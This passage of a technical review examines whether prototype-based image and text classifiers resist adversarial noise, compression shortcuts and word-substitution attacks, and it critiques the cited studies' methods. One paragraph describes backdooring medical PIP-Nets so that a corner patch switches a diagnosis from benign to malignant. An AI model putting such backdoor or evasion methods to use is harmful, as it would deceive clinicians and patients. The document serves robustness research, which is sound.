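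Because ProtoPNet uses only the highest similarity in the grid, the explanation can also change without changing the label. Suppose a head prototype has a similarity of 4.0 at the bird's head and 0.5 at its stomach, and an attacker changes these to 1.0 and 4.5. The explanation now wrongly presents the stomach as a head, but the prototype's score has risen from 4.0 to 4.5, which counts as more evidence for the correct species.

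### Noise that turns a stomach into a head

To test this attack, Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNets with three embedding networks on CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, using ten prototypes per species. For a correctly classified bird, they picked a prototype that matched a sensible place and used 40 steps of PGD to lower the similarity there and raise it somewhere else. The noise had an ℓ∞ size of at most 8/255 and covered only the relevant patches. In one example, a head prototype matched the stomach more strongly after the attack than it had matched the head before. All the noisy images kept their correct labels, but this is a weak test of how robust the labels are, since the attack increased the evidence for the right class.

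To measure how often the attack works, Hoffmann and colleagues took 200 correctly classified photographs and tried to move each of the five best-matching prototypes. They counted a success if at least one of the five moved. Separately, they attacked the labels of the whole test set with ten steps of PGD at the same size, and they repeated both tests on networks trained on adversarial images:

| Embedding network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Explanation moved |
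|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 75.8% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-34 | Standard | 79.6% | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 56.3% | 15.8% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Adversarial | 58.8% | 24.2% | 27.0% |

With standard training, ProtoPNet misclassified every photograph under the attack on the labels. Hoffmann and colleagues did not attack an ordinary network for comparison, but it could not have done worse, so ProtoPNet has no advantage at this perturbation size, though it might have one at smaller sizes.

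Adversarial training made the labels and explanations more robust but lowered clean accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The networks still misclassified most of the attacked photographs. Ten steps of PGD is a fairly weak attack by current standards, so the true robust accuracy may be lower than the measured 15.8% and 24.2%.

Nakka and Salzmann (2020), in *Towards Robust Fine-grained Recognition by Maximal Separation of Discriminative Features*, had already combined adversarial training with a loss that pushes the prototypes further apart. On photographs of cars, their network was more accurate under every ℓ∞ attack they tried than a ProtoPNet with adversarial training alone. They observed that attacks still lowered the similarity to the best-matching prototypes, but did not move the features close enough to other prototypes to change the label. This fits the margin argument, although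 it shows an advantage over another prototype network, not over a linear last layer.

### Compression artefacts as a clue to the species

In their other experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues used JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller and leaves artefacts that people barely notice. They compressed the training images of 100 randomly chosen species, out of 200, to 20% quality. Something similar could happen by accident if a dataset combines photographs from several sources. They then showed the trained networks test photographs of those 100 species, both with and without compression.

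In their examples, similarity to the best-matching prototype dropped sharply when the artefacts were missing, even though the two versions looked alike to people. The ranking of the prototypes also changed, so the best matches for the compressed photograph were often not the best matches for the clean one. The networks had learned these species from compressed images, and the clean versions no longer matched. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023) instead describes the result as lower similarity for perturbed images.

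In this experiment, many of the labels changed too. These are the accuracies, including those of networks trained with a remedy, which was to compress each training image with a probability of 50%, whatever its species:

| Training images | Test images | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clean | All clean | 75.8% | 79.6% | 76.4% |
| Half the species compressed | Same species compressed | 80.2% | 82.1% | 81.1% |
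| Half the species compressed | All clean | 44.8% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Compressed at random | Half the species compressed | 74.7% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| Compressed at random | All clean | 76.3% | 77.7% | 76.3% |

The photographs of the other 100 species are the same in both tests, so the entire loss of accuracy comes from the species whose artefacts were removed. If the ResNet-18 network was equally accurate on both halves at first, its accuracy on those species fell from about 80% to about 9%.

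The networks had apparently learned to use the artefacts as a clue. With the artefacts present, they were more accurate than networks trained on clean images, probably because the clue narrowed the choice to 100 species. Removing the artefacts is therefore a harsher test than adding a little noise unrelated to the classes. An ordinary network might well have learned the same shortcut, but Hoffmann and colleagues didn't test one. Their experiment does show that comparing images with prototypes doesn't prevent this problem, and that the explanation may hide it. A user who sees two similar wings side by side can't tell that the match depends on compression artefacts.

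Training on compressed photographs worked well for the predicted labels. Accuracy on clean photographs was 1.9 percentage points lower than with normal training for ResNet-34 and hardly changed for the other two networks. Compressing the photographs of half the species lowered overall accuracy by only 1.1 to 1.7 points, or roughly 2 to 3.5 points on the compressed photographs alone. Compression also changed the similarities to prototypes less than before, but it still changed them. Hoffmann and colleagues write that both of their remedies reduce accuracy, but nearly all of the reduction came from adversarial training. However, the networks trained on exactly the kind and strength of compression used in the test, so their results might not carry over to other noise.

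### Measuring whether a prototype stays on the same part

Hoffmann and colleagues mostly showed individual examples. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) introduced a stability score to compare networks systematically. The score uses the labels in CUB-200-2011 that mark 15 body parts in each photograph. For each prototype, Huang and colleagues draw a box of 72 by 72 pixels around its best match in a photograph and list the body parts inside. They then add noise to the photograph and make the list again. A prototype's score is the share of its class's test images for which the two lists are identical, and the network's score is the average over all prototypes.

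The table gives stability under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Accuracy is for clean images.

| Network | Stability with ResNet-34 | Range over five embedding networks | Accuracy with ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | – | – | 82.3% |
| ProtoTree | 21.6% | 19.8–28.9% | 70.1% |
| ProtoPNet | 53.8% | 53.8–60.4% | 79.2% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 57.0% | 53.5–64.7% | 81.1% |
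| ProtoPool | 57.6% | 55.3–62.7% | 80.3% |
| TesNet | 65.4% | 58.2–67.5% | 82.8% |
| Huang and colleagues' network | 72.1% | 63.5–72.1% | 84.0% |

ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, ProtoPool shares them between classes, and Deformable ProtoPNet lets the pieces of a prototype move relative to each other. TesNet projects the grid vector onto the prototype instead of measuring the distance between them. Huang and colleagues also calculated the score with noise optimised by PGD to disturb the matches, and report results consistent with those for Gaussian noise.

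In ProtoPNet, random noise alone changed the list of body parts inside a prototype's box in 40% to 46% of cases. The score is strict, because a box that shifts by a few pixels may lose one marked point and count as unstable. It can also be too generous, since a prototype that matches empty background before and after the noise has two empty lists and counts as stable.

An ordinary network has no prototypes and therefore no stability score, so the score can't show whether prototypes make a classifier more robust. It also doesn't count how many labels changed. Huang and colleagues found that more accurate part-prototype networks generally had higher stability when the embedding network was the same. But they measured accuracy on clean images, and the relationship doesn't always hold. A ProtoTree with a better embedding network reached 82.2% accuracy but only 18.4% stability.

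Huang and colleagues built their own network by changing ProtoPNet in three steps. They first replaced the distance-based similarity with an inner product, as in TesNet, and changed some of the training settings and losses. With ResNet-34, these revisions raised stability from 53.8% to 66.3%. They then changed the last layer so that each class score is a weighted average of the similarities to that class's own prototypes. This prevents a strong match from counting against the prototype's own class, as it can in ProtoPNet, and it raised stability to 69.9%. Finally, they trained the deep layers to preserve the spatial layout found in the early layers, which raised stability to 72.1%. With VGG-19, the initial revisions lowered stability from 60.4% to 56.9%, and it rose clearly above ProtoPNet's level, to 63.5%, only with both later changes.

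### Changing pixels outside the highlighted region

Each grid vector may depend on pixels far outside the box shown to the user, although a user who sees a box around a bird's head will assume that the match depends on what is inside it. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* by letting PGD change only the pixels outside the box around the best match. They limited the changes to 0.4, which is much larger than Hoffmann and colleagues' limit of 8/255, or about 0.03.

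The similarity of the best match fell by an average of 23.7% in ProtoPNet but only 3.4% in TesNet. Sacha and colleagues removed TesNet's special training losses one after another, and the network remained about as robust. They therefore suspect that its robustness comes from its similarity function. This is plausible, because ProtoPNet's similarity function uses a logarithm that is steep for close matches.

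The attack was designed to weaken one prototype, not to change the label, but it also lowered accuracy from 76.4% to 68.2% for ProtoPNet, from 82.5% to 70.4% for ProtoTree, from 81.6% to 75.8% for TesNet and from 80.8% to 76.0% for ProtoPool. An attack designed to change the label would probably have lowered accuracy more. The experiment again included no ordinary network for comparison.

Sacha and colleagues also found a simple remedy, covering random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise. This change alone raised ProtoPNet's accuracy to 78.6% on clean images and 77.0% on attacked ones. So explanations can be made more stable without the loss of accuracy that adversarial training caused. But the remedy only made the network depend less on distant parts of the image, and it may not help against noise on the bird's head.

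The ranking of the networks also depends on the test. ProtoTree had the lowest stability under Gaussian noise and lost the most accuracy in Sacha and colleagues' test. But Nauta and Seifert describe another study in which ProtoTree kept the same prototypes when an image was cropped or rotated, while ProtoPNet switched to different ones, some from other classes.

### Training on two views of the same image

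PIP-Net, which Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), in *PIP-Net*, proposed partly in response to Hoffmann and colleagues, includes small changes in its training. The network receives two altered versions of each image that people would still consider similar. For each position in the grid, it calculates the probabilities that the patch belongs to each prototype, and training pushes the two versions towards the same answer. The loss at each position is

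−log(z′ · z″)

where z′ and z″ are the two lists of probabilities. If both versions assign the patch to the same prototype with certainty, the loss is zero. If one gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other 0.6 and 0.4, the dot product is 0.58 and the loss is 0.54. A further loss prevents the network from assigning every patch to a single prototype.

PIP-Net's prototypes correspond to body parts much better than ProtoPNet's. Nauta and colleagues checked how often the ten test patches that best matched each prototype contained the same part. The average was 93% for the better of PIP-Net's two versions and 46% for ProtoPNet. But these images were clean, and the main experiments include no test with noise, compression or attacks. Nauta and Seifert point out that one could add noise and compression to the changes made to training images, which would probably help against those particular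 changes, as it did for ProtoPNet.

The argument about distances also fits PIP-Net less well than it fits ProtoPNet. Each PIP-Net prototype is a single output of the embedding network rather than a stored vector, so there is no distance for the triangle inequality to apply to.

### Tampering with the prototypes

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, attacked part-prototype networks by altering the trained model. In ProtoViT, a bird classifier based on a vision transformer, they replaced the prototypes with the most similar patches from photographs of cars, then adjusted the last layer. Accuracy fell only from 87.2% to 85.7% with the best of three embedding networks, and from 84.5% to 77.8% with the smallest. In one example, the model's strongest evidence that a bird was a least auklet was the resemblance between its eye and a car's headlight.

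This matters for the claim that prototype networks are robust because altered inputs still resemble familiar patterns, even though noise wasn't tested. A network can classify birds well using patterns that no person would associate with birds. If two patches can be close in the embedding while looking completely different, we can't assume that patches that look almost the same will stay close.

Baniecki and Biecek also planted backdoors in PIP-Nets that classified skin lesions and bone X-rays. They trained the networks further so that a small patch in a corner of the image would switch the diagnosis, for example from benign to malignant. The patch changed the prediction in about 85% of cases, while accuracy on images without the patch fell by up to five percentage points. One version of the attack kept the explanation almost the same, so a stable explanation does not guarantee a stable label.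 Hoffmann and colleagues' attack did the reverse, changing the explanation but not the label.

These medical PIP-Nets were also less reliable at rejecting images unlike their training data. Nauta and colleagues reported that a PIP-Net trained on cats and dogs accepted only 12.9% of bird photographs when they set it to accept 95% of cat and dog photographs. Baniecki and Biecek's networks accepted about 65% of bird photographs as skin lesions or X-rays.

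### Tests on standard sets of corrupted images

The easiest way to check the claim about random noise would be to compare ProtoPNet with an ordinary network of the same embedding design on a standard set of corrupted images. There seems to be no published comparison of this kind for ProtoPNet or its variants. In 2023, Nauta and Seifert left the question of whether prototype-based models are more robust than standard classifiers to future research. The closest result they describe comes from ProtoPShare, a variant that merges similar prototypes. Its developers found that even large changes to the brightness, contrast, colours and perspective of images lowered the accuracy of ProtoPShare and ProtoPNet only slightly, but an ordinary network might have done just as well.

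Researchers have begun to run such tests on other kinds of prototype classifier. *RECAP* (2026) tests a classifier that compares prototypes with the activity of a recurrent network. It trains this classifier and the baselines, which include the convolutional network ResNet-18, on clean MNIST digits and tests them on 15 types of corruption at five strengths.

*Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) tests models on colour photographs from CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with 19 types of corruption. All the models compared were trained on adversarial images. The prototype model had the highest accuracy at every strength of corruption, but its average was only 0.57% above that of plain adversarial training. Prototypes therefore seem to add little robustness, at least when models are already adversarially trained.

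## Text classifiers under word and character changes

An attacker can change a photograph imperceptibly, but can change a text only by whole characters or words. Text therefore needs a separate test of whether a slightly altered input still resembles the same prototypes, and Sourati and colleagues ran the most direct one. They added prototypes to three language models and attacked each model with and without them. With the best settings, the prototype versions did better against every attack aimed at them. But Sourati and colleagues chose those settings for their robustness, which makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from the prototypes.

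### Four losses and three language models

The embedding networks are BERT, ELECTRA and the encoder half of BART, all language models that had already learned from large amounts of text. The prototypes start at random positions and belong to no class. The last layer multiplies the distances by weights and adds no constants. Training lowers the loss

L = L_class + λ_c L_cluster + λ_i L_interpret − λ_s L_separate

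L_class penalises wrong labels. L_cluster is the average distance from each training text to its nearest prototype. L_interpret is the average distance from each prototype to its nearest training text. Keeping this distance small lets people read that text as a stand-in for the prototype. L_separate is the average distance between prototypes and has a minus sign, so training pushes them apart.

If three texts lie at 1, 4 and 9 on a line and two prototypes lie at 2 and 8, the texts are 1, 2 and 1 away from their nearest prototypes, so L_cluster is 1.33. Each prototype is 1 away from its nearest text, so L_interpret is 1. The prototypes are 6 apart, so L_separate is 6.

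Training all layers of the language models together with the prototypes did not converge, so Sourati and colleagues froze all but the last layer of each model. They froze the same layers in the baselines, which end in an ordinary linear layer. This makes the comparison fair, but the experiment doesn't show whether prototypes would beat an ordinary classifier with all its layers trained, which is how developers often train them.

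The prototypes also make the models larger. Each one adds 393,216 parameters (512 × 768), so a prototype seems to be a list of 512 vectors, one for each position in the text, rather than a single vector. With 64 prototypes, the models have 18% to 23% more parameters than the baselines, so the two versions differ in size as well as in the form of their decision rule.

The classifiers sorted IMDB film reviews into positive and negative, AG News articles into four topics, and DBPedia descriptions of Wikipedia articles into nine categories. On unaltered texts, the accuracy of the two versions differed by at most 0.8 percentage points.

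### Attacks aimed at the tested classifier

All five attacks are black-box. A typical one measures how much the classifier's confidence in the right class falls when a word is missing, then alters the most influential words until the predicted label changes. The attacks differ mainly in the changes they make. TextFooler and PWWS substitute synonyms. BAE uses BERT to find words that fit the context. DeepWordBug changes characters, and TextBugger uses misspellings, look-alike characters and similar words.

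Sourati and colleagues aimed for 800 successful perturbations per attack and classifier. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over the three language models and three datasets:

| Attack | Ordinary last layer | Prototypes, best settings | Prototypes, average over settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 34.8% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| DeepWordBug | 57.8% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| TextBugger | 53.4% | 31.8% | 41.3% |
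| PWWS | 67.5% | 46.8% | 55.7% |
| TextFooler | 84.5% | 61.8% | 72.5% |

TextFooler was the strongest attack. With the best settings, prototypes lowered its success rate from 88.8% to 70.5% for BERT on AG News, and from 100% to 73.1% for BART on IMDB. Robust accuracy rose from about 10% to 27% in the first case and from zero to about 26% in the second. These are large improvements, but the attack still fooled the classifiers on most texts.

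Sourati and colleagues also measured how many words the attacker had to change. On IMDB, TextFooler changed 5.0% of the words when BERT used its ordinary last layer and 15.4% when it used the best prototype settings. For a review of average length, 234 tokens (words or pieces of words), that is about 12 changes compared with 36. Prototypes raised the number of changed words in 71% of cases with the best settings, but in only 31% when averaged over all settings. This measure can mislead if it covers only successful attacks, because a more robust classifier may resist attacks on the harder texts, leaving only the easily attacked ones in the average.

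### The best of 270 settings

Sourati and colleagues tried two distance measures, five numbers of prototypes (2, 4, 8, 16 and 64) and three values (0, 0.9 and 10) for each of the three λ weights. That makes up to 2 × 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 270 combinations for each language model, and the main results come from the most robust combinations. The ordinary classifiers had none of these settings, so their results involved no comparable selection.

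Choosing the best of many results produces an apparent advantage even if all the classifiers are equally good. Suppose that 270 prototype classifiers all have a true attack success rate of 80%, and that chance in training and testing gives the measured rates a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the measurements are normally distributed, the lowest of the 270 will on average be about 2.8 standard deviations below the mean, at 71.6%. A single measurement of an ordinary classifier with the same true rate would on average be 80%, so the selected prototype classifier would seem more than eight points better.

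When TextFooler attacked BERT on AG News, its success rate was 88.8% with the ordinary last layer, 82.1% on average across the prototype settings, and 70.5% with the best of them. The best setting thus lowered the rate by 18.3 points, while the average reduction was 6.7 points. Chance alone could account for the 11.6-point difference between the best setting and the average if results varied by chance with a standard deviation of about 4 points, but some settings may also really be better than others. Sourati and colleagues don't report retraining the best classifier from new random starting points, or choosing the settings on one set of attacked texts and testing them on another, either of which could help settle the question.

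They also don't say whether they chose the settings separately for each attack. If they did, a developer who doesn't know which attack to expect couldn't match the best results.

Prototypes still have an advantage against targeted attacks when results are averaged across settings, but it is smaller. The average prototype setting did better than the ordinary last layer in 44 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack, and tied in the other. The attacks' mean success rate across all 45 was 59.6% with the ordinary last layer, 47.6% with the average prototype setting and 37.8% with the best. The average setting therefore achieved a little more than half of the best setting's improvement.

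This average may understate the prototype classifiers' robustness, since it includes settings that a sensible developer would avoid. For example, when λ_s is 10 and the other two weights are zero, the formula favors moving the prototypes ever further apart. On the other hand, attack success rate doesn't reflect any loss of clean accuracy in the poorer settings, though such a loss probably wouldn't reverse the result. On average across settings, the attacks failed on 52.4% of the correctly classified texts, compared with 40.4% for the ordinary classifiers. The prototype classifiers' clean accuracy would have to fall from about 93% to about 72% for the robust accuracies to be equal.

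For BART on DBPedia, the best and average success rates are both 14.7% for DeepWordBug and both 28.7% for PWWS. Sourati and colleagues probably tried far fewer than 270 settings there, because that many classifiers would be very unlikely to all do equally well.

### Perturbations collected from other models

In a second test, Sourati and colleagues attacked BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT with ordinary last layers and kept the perturbations of texts for which the attack fooled all three. They then gave these ready-made perturbations to the classifiers they wanted to compare. This also allowed them to include ordinary classifiers with adversarial training. The table shows accuracy on the perturbed texts, averaged over the five attacks and three datasets:

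| Language model | Ordinary last layer | Prototypes, best settings | Prototypes, average over settings | Ordinary last layer, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 74.3% | 78.3% | 70.2% | 86.1% |
| BERT | 73.6% | 77.0% | 72.4% | 80.6% |
| ELECTRA | 79.2% | 83.6% | 74.0% | 81.5% |

With the best settings, prototypes beat the ordinary last layer in 45 of 48 conditions, or 93.7%. Sourati and colleagues describe this figure as a share of "all variations of experimental setups and hyperparameters", but it matches the count for the best settings only. Averaged over settings, prototypes did at least as well in 15 of 48 conditions, or 31.2%, including one tie. The advantage on collected perturbations therefore depends on choosing the right settings.

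The test also somewhat favours prototypes, because all the perturbations came from models with ordinary last layers. Such perturbations may exploit weaknesses that ordinary classifiers share but differently built ones lack. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment, adversarial digits made for one network carried over to a plain linear classifier much more often than to a distance-based one.

BERT had a particular disadvantage because it was one of the three models used to create the perturbations. Sourati and colleagues tried to avoid this by testing a smaller version, BERT-medium, but they list the tested version at 110 million parameters, the size of the standard BERT-base. Either version is closely related to a model that the perturbations were designed to fool, so the BERT results are less informative about a new attack than those for BART and ELECTRA.

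Adversarial training beat the best prototype settings in 71.2% of conditions. Most of the exceptions were on AG News, where ELECTRA did better with prototypes than with adversarial training under all five attacks, and adversarial training did worse than no special training under three of them. Adversarial training had the advantage of extra examples from the collected perturbations, which prepared the classifier for the same kinds of attack. Sourati and colleagues point out that prototypes need no such extra data. They didn't test the two methods together or run targeted attacks on the adversarially trained classifiers.

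They also used 148 perturbed film-review sentences from AdvGLUE, a public test set whose makers filtered the examples partly by hand. Even averaged over settings, prototypes improved accuracy with all three language models, from 29.8% to 37.6% for BART, from 42.0% to 47.1% for BERT and from 44.3% to 56.4% for ELECTRA. With so few sentences, each figure has a standard error of about 4 points. But this is the only set of collected perturbations on which the average prototype setting did consistently better, and Sourati and colleagues didn't make it themselves.

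In every condition, at least one prototype classifier was also more accurate than GPT-4o and Llama 3, two large language models from 2024. This is weak evidence of robustness. GPT-4o classified only 71.4% of unaltered AG News articles correctly, and it did better than that on the perturbed articles for four of the five attacks. It apparently had trouble with the categories, which it had to apply without training on the dataset. On IMDB, where GPT-4o did well on clean reviews, ELECTRA with an ordinary last layer also beat it on all five sets of perturbed reviews.

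### When an attack cannot tell which word to change

On average across settings, prototypes helped against targeted attacks but not against most collected perturbations. This may be because the two results use different measures. Poor clean accuracy in some settings lowers accuracy on collected perturbations but doesn't affect attack success rate. Another possibility is that the targeted attacks had trouble finding damaging changes that do exist, the text equivalent of gradient masking.

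Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) showed in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* that a classifier can be made to look robust just by multiplying its scores by a large number. Suppose a review's score for "positive" is 3 higher than its score for "negative", and removing a certain word reduces the gap to 2. The classifier's confidence then falls from 95% to 88%, so the attacker learns that the word matters. If someone multiplies all the scores by 20, the gaps become 60 and 40, and the computer rounds both confidences to exactly 100%. The classifier still gives every text the same label, but the attacker can no longer see which word to change.

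Raina and colleagues made an ordinary classifier of film reviews overconfident and ran four of the five attacks that Sourati and colleagues used. Accuracy rose from 17.8% to 54.4% under TextFooler and from 20.1% to 65.6% under DeepWordBug. They then rescaled the classifier's scores to make its confidences realistic again, used those confidences to search for perturbations, and applied the perturbations to the overconfident classifier. Its accuracy under TextFooler fell back to 17.8%. Several published forms of adversarial training produced the same false robustness when they included a step that made the classifiers overconfident.

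Sourati and colleagues report no such check, and a last layer that receives distances could easily produce unusually high or low confidence. But their results don't look much like those of an overconfident classifier. In Raina and colleagues' experiment, overconfidence cut TextFooler's success rate by about half and BAE's by only about a tenth. Prototypes cut TextFooler's success rate by 14% and BAE's by 18%, averaged over settings. Overconfidence is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but ruling it out would require repeating Sourati and colleagues' tests with rescaled scores.

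Another useful check would be a white-box attack, which Sourati and colleagues did not run. An attacker who knows the prototypes and the last layer's weights might do considerably better than their results suggest.

Raina and colleagues also found a training change that seems to make classifiers truly more robust. Dividing the scores by 200 during training makes the network push the scores of the classes further apart. With miscalibration corrected, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 18.8% to 26.8%, while accuracy on clean texts fell by one percentage point. The classifier kept its ordinary last layer, so wider separation between classes can help without prototypes.

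### Too few prototypes and clusters that are too tight

Sourati and colleagues varied one setting at a time and kept the others at their best values. Robustness hardly depended on the distance measure, the interpretability loss or the separation loss. The margin argument doesn't apply directly to cosine distance, so one might expect Euclidean distance to do better if margins were the main source of the improvement. The similar results for the two distances are therefore some evidence against that explanation.

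Two prototypes were too few, but larger numbers all gave similar results. The design of the last layer helps explain why. It adds no constants, so multiplying all the distances by the same factor doesn't change the label. With two prototypes, the label therefore depends only on the ratio between the two distances, and DBPedia's nine categories have to share that ratio's range. A third prototype adds a second ratio, which gives the categories much more room.

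Robustness does not keep improving as the number of prototypes grows from 4 to 64, although one would expect it to if it came from prototypes that capture many aspects of a text's meaning. The prototypes that Sourati and colleagues inspected mostly stood for whole categories. For example, the texts closest to one prototype described a Russian footballer and a character in an American soap opera, who have little in common except that DBPedia classifies both as "Agent".

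Giving more weight to the clustering loss, L_cluster, made the classifiers less robust, even though this loss pulls every text closer to a prototype. L_cluster ignores classes, so it can fall when a text moves towards a prototype that mainly attracts texts of another class. Yang and colleagues' prototype loss, by contrast, uses only prototypes of the correct class.

Training can also reduce L_cluster by moving all the embeddings and prototypes closer together. Like any rescaling of the embeddings, this doesn't make the classifier harder to attack. Giving L_cluster a weight of 10 makes training favor this shrinkage more, relative to getting the labels right.

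Sourati and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that strong clustering leaves less variety among the embeddings. They cite the distances between texts and prototypes, which they say became smaller. But the standard deviation they report is about nine times larger with the stronger clustering, at 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ compared with 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. Both numbers describe distances after an unspecified transformation and are small enough that they could be rounding errors, so the reason for the loss of robustness is less clear than the loss itself.

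Sourati and colleagues also use prototypes to explain individual mistakes. In one example, TextFooler altered a description of Saint Eigrad, a sixth-century Welsh saint, by replacing "saint" with "street". The two prototypes that contributed most to the decision both stood for "Agent" before the change, but the top two afterwards both stood for "Place", which was also the new predicted label. This helps the user understand the error. Changing a word or two can make a text resemble different prototypes, although in this case a person might also label a street as a place.

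### Changes that nobody optimised

All five attacks search for harmful changes, so they don't test the claim that prototypes help with ordinary noise. The paper's closest test of that claim used paraphrases written by GPT-3.5, which lowered accuracy by at most 1.7 percentage points with or without prototypes. There was therefore almost no lost accuracy for prototypes to recover.

Typing errors are a harder test. In *ProtoTTA*, Abootorabi, Mousavi and colleagues (2026) trained ProtoLens, a 2025 text classifier that compares parts of a review with 50 prototypes, on Yelp reviews. They tested it on Amazon reviews with five kinds of typing error, each in 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the words. Accuracy was 92.0% on clean reviews and averaged 80.8% over the 20 combinations of error type and rate. When the errors came from hitting a neighbouring key, accuracy was 89.4% with 20% of the words affected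 and 71.5% with 80%.

ProtoLens is thus robust to moderate numbers of typing errors, but the experiment included no classifier without prototypes, and one built on the same language model might do as well. Abootorabi and colleagues regard prototype classifiers as vulnerable to such changes and propose adjusting some of the classifier's parameters as new texts arrive, so that each text matches the relevant prototypes either clearly or not at all. On the reviews with typing errors, this raised average accuracy only from 80.8% to 81.3%.

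*Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) uses prototypes differently, in a small language model that predicts the next word, and compares this model with other architectures. In most language models of this kind, a mechanism called attention lets each word draw on earlier ones. This model instead has 32 prototypes per layer, which direct information from earlier words into separate channels. It is not strictly a prototype classifier, because its output also depends on information that bypasses the prototypes.

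They made 3,500 pairs of sentences that differ in wording but not in meaning, and measured how much each model's predictions for the next word changed. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if the predictions are identical. LLaMA here stands for a model with ordinary attention that Yordanov and colleagues trained on the same texts, and Mamba for one with neither attention nor prototypes:

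| Change | Prototypes | LLaMA | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 0.207 | 0.227 | 0.076 |
| Spelling variants | 0.026 | 0.063 | 0.005 |
| Synonyms | 0.113 | 0.145 | 0.013 |
| Word forms | 0.050 | 0.227 | 0.048 |
| Punctuation | 0.398 | 0.174 | 0.443 |
| Abbreviations | 0.417 | 0.333 | 0.144 |
| Contractions | 0.082 | 0.045 | 0.010 |

The prototype model's predictions changed less than LLaMA's under four kinds of perturbation and more under the other three. Its advantage for typing errors was small. Mamba's predictions changed least in every category except punctuation, so a model can be stable without prototypes. But stability is desirable only if the model still responds to changes in meaning, and Mamba's predictions changed very little when a sentence was negated. The divergence was 0.006 for Mamba, compared with 0.028 for LLaMA and 0.081 for the prototype model.

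Yordanov and colleagues also tested whether the prototypes were responsible for the stability. They ran the model on an altered sentence but forced it to route information through the prototypes exactly as it had for the original. This reduced the divergence from 0.208 to 0.186 for typing errors and from 0.113 to 0.109 for synonyms. They conclude that prototypes contribute to robustness. The more natural reading is that the altered words disturbed the routing and that this caused a small part of the change in the predictions.

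Other recent work on prototype text classifiers has focused on accuracy and interpretability. *Language Model Meets Prototypes* (2024) calls one such classifier robust, but bases this on the fact that 90% to 95% of its prototypes remain distinct from one another when their number varies between 10 and 40. No one seems to have published a replication of Sourati and colleagues' attacks.

Defences that don't use prototypes can also reduce the success of attacks substantially. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) compares defences on film-review sentences, where TextFooler succeeded 91.0% of the time against an undefended classifier. Several forms of adversarial training barely helped, but a method called TTSO reduced the success rate to 42.5% without lowering clean accuracy. In Sourati and colleagues' experiments, the best prototype settings reduced TextFooler's average success rate from 84.5%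 to 61.8%. The two methods can't be ranked from these figures because the models and texts differ, and no one appears to have compared them directly.

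## Deep defences built on class centres, attacked again

Classifiers that store prototypes as images are too inaccurate on photographs, so researchers trained deep networks to gather the features of each class around a centre. In 2018 and 2019, several groups proposed such defences, or ones that compare an input with its neighbours in the embedding. They reported considerable robustness to white-box attacks, even without training on adversarial images. Stronger attacks soon removed most or all of this robustness. A network that combined class centres with adversarial training stayed fairly robust, probably because of the adversarial training.

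### Two ways to separate the classes

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, blame adversarial examples on classes that lie too close together in the embedding. They give each class j a learned prototype w_j. For an image with features f and correct class y, among k classes, their prototype conformity loss is

‖f − w_y‖ − 1/(k − 1) × Σ_{j≠y} ( ‖f − w_j‖ + ‖w_y − w_j‖ )

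The loss falls when the features move towards their own prototype and away from the others, and when the prototypes move apart. Mustafa and colleagues add it to the usual softmax loss at several depths of the network. In their tests they classify with an ordinary softmax layer, but they found that choosing the nearest prototype worked equally well.

In the running example, with prototypes at (0, 0) and (10, 0) and features at (3, 4), the loss is 5 − (8.06 + 10) = −13.06. If the network makes all features and prototypes ten times larger, the loss falls to −130.6, although the image is as easy to attack as before. Mustafa and colleagues state a condition for guaranteed robustness, which amounts to the margin argument. But their loss doesn't on its own limit how far a permitted perturbation can move the features, and they don't calculate this distance for their networks.

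Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, fix the centres before training, which prevents this kind of enlargement. They place the centres at equal distances from the origin and as far apart as possible. Three centres form an equilateral triangle, for example, and four form a regular tetrahedron. Training then minimises the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss,

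½ ‖z − μ_y‖²

where z is the embedding and μ_y is the centre of the correct class. Pang and colleagues argue that softmax training scatters the features because it only compares scores, whereas their loss produces dense clusters.

The network assigns an image to the class with the nearest centre. With one centre per class, this rule is linear, so any gain in robustness must come from training.

With ten classes and centres of length 10, which Pang and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, any two centres are 14.9 apart. An image whose features lie exactly on its centre is therefore about 7.5 from the nearest decision boundary. A perturbation at the standard ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, so a network that stretches it by a factor of 4.3 towards another centre can move the features to the boundary.

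Both groups reported large improvements on CIFAR-10. Under ten steps of PGD with an ℓ∞ size of 0.03, Mustafa and colleagues' network kept 27.2% accuracy, compared with 0.01% for the same network with ordinary training. Adding adversarial training raised this to 46.7%. Under 50 steps at 8/255, Pang and colleagues' larger network kept 31.4%, compared with 2.9% for softmax. With adversarial training on a smaller network, the two methods were almost equal, at 55.0% for the centre loss and 53.9% for softmax.

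### The claims beside the later results

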